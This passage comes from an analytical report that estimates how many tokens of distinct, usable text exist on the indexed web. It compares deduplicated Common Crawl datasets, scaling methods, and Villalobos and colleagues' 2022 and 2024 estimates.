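3. Deleting passages of 500 bytes or more that appeared repeatedly, apart from at least one copy of each, removed 14% of the remaining text.

The first step left one distinct text for every three documents. This is close to the archive's 3.4 captures per URL, although the two ratios measure different things. Comparing texts finds copies at different URLs, which counting URLs misses, but it counts a page again whenever its text changes.

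If the same ratio applied to the entire collection, the 300 trillion tokens counted across all captures would shrink to about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. That estimate is probably a little low, because the filters kept better pages, and *Olmo 3* cites earlier findings that documents with many copies tend to be higher quality.

Removing near-copies as well makes the reduction larger. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English and French language models, describes TxT360, an English dataset whose makers removed near-duplicates across 99 snapshots. This cut the dataset by 80% to 4.83 trillion tokens, so it must have had about 24 trillion before. *Gaperon* also reports doing the same with the French part of another Common Crawl dataset, which shrank by 77%, from 3.5 trillion tokens to 822 billion, so repetition on this scale is not limited to English.

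Olmo 3's web text also lets us check bytes per token on far more text than Villalobos and colleagues sampled. The final 9.7 billion documents have 36.5 trillion bytes of text and about 8.14 trillion tokens, or 4.5 bytes per token. That agrees with the 4.4 Villalobos and colleagues found for English web pages with GPT-4's tokenizer, from which Olmo's tokenizer derives. The check doesn't cover other languages, where the ratio is lower and more uncertain.

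These collections don't provide a check on the total for the indexed web, because they come from Common Crawl and contain nothing from the pages it missed. They support the estimate of tokens per page, but not the page count, which is the largest source of uncertainty.

### Scaling up from filtered text

A 2024 estimate by the blog Educating Silicon starts from the text that remains after filtering. Its author put raw Common Crawl at no less than 100 trillion tokens, but didn't try for a more exact number because so much of the archive is junk and duplication. The calculation of useful web text instead has three steps:

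1. Start with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens of filtered English text.
2. Add other languages. If English makes up 45% of Common Crawl, there should be about 15 × 55/45 = 18 trillion tokens of similar quality in the rest.
3. Allow for pages that Common Crawl doesn't have. The author guessed that there were another 30–75 trillion tokens in English and put all high-quality web text at 60–160 trillion.

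The author added the third step after publication, when several readers said that Common Crawl lacks much of the useful web. This step has by far the largest effect on the result, and the author calls the reasoning behind it extremely crude. The guess for English is two to five times the size of FineWeb, which is at least consistent with an index three to five times the size of Common Crawl.

Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on 10–40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Filtering their raw total of 510 trillion tokens to that share would leave 51–204 trillion, which includes Educating Silicon's whole range.

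The agreement is weaker than it looks, because FineWeb keeps duplicates from different snapshots by design. Educating Silicon notes that removing them would cut the 15 trillion tokens to 3 or 4 trillion. Scaling up that smaller total the same way would give only about 12–43 trillion.

The two deduplicated English datasets give intermediate results. Dividing Olmo 3's 8.14 trillion tokens by English's 45% share gives 18 trillion, and multiplying that by the ratio of 250 billion indexed pages to 75 billion URLs gives 60 trillion. The same calculation for TxT360's 4.83 trillion tokens gives 36 trillion. These results are 7–12% of 510 trillion, near or below the bottom of the 10–40% range.

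The 510 trillion figure is larger than the filtered datasets partly because it includes menus, which they leave out. The datasets' makers may also have filtered more strictly than necessary. But the comparison suggests that the indexed web has tens of trillions of tokens of distinct, usable text, unless the uncrawled pages have much more of it than the crawled ones.

### An estimate that starts from people

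Villalobos and colleagues also made an estimate without using page counts. From user statistics for the major online platforms, they estimated that people uploaded 180–500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. They assumed that the average user had always written the same amount, scaled the figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval from 1,900 to 5,200 trillion.

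This total includes posts on closed platforms such as Facebook, which search engines mostly can't index, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web. The limit is loose, since it is six times the median of 510 trillion.

Reddit comes closer to a direct check, because its pages are public and indexed. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Reddit holds 600 billion tokens and attracts 0.44% of web traffic. If text is spread across the web in proportion to traffic, the whole web would hold about 140 trillion tokens. But the same calculation with Facebook's figures gives 3,000 trillion, and Villalobos and colleagues expect these results to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

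The Reddit estimate is also inconsistent. The paper gives 60,000 posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens per day, which comes to about 5 billion tokens a year, but it states a yearly total of 75 billion. The daily numbers are probably wrong, because using them would lower the estimate for the web from 140 trillion tokens to about 9 trillion, far less than Common Crawl alone contains.

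### The 2022 version and later revisions

In the first version of the paper, in 2022, Villalobos, Ho and their co-authors estimated the size of the indexed web without Common Crawl. They multiplied the "tens of billions" of websites reported on de Kunder's tracking page by an assumed 500 to 50,000 words per site. This gave between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion words, or roughly 12 to 1,250 trillion tokens. The 2024 median falls within that hundredfold range, so the later version mostly narrowed the earlier estimate rather than contradicting it.

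The 2022 version used Common Crawl to estimate how fast text accumulates. It started from 5–10 TB of compressed plain text in each monthly release and assumed that half was new, because half the URLs were. After allowing for compression, it estimated 8.3 to 44 trillion new words a year, or about 10–55 trillion tokens. Today's snapshots give a figure near the low end of that range, since about 8 billion new URLs a year, at 1,750 tokens each, would add 14 trillion tokens.

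For the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues measured the length of pages in Common Crawl and applied it to a new count of Google's index. They also changed their view of which text is good enough to train on. In 2022 they had estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming it was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated works such as books and scientific papers. They later raised that figure fivefold, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections.

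In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that produced the estimate, still listed the June 2024 results on the paper's page. The paper's formula allows the stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year, so 510 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 510–617 trillion in 2026.
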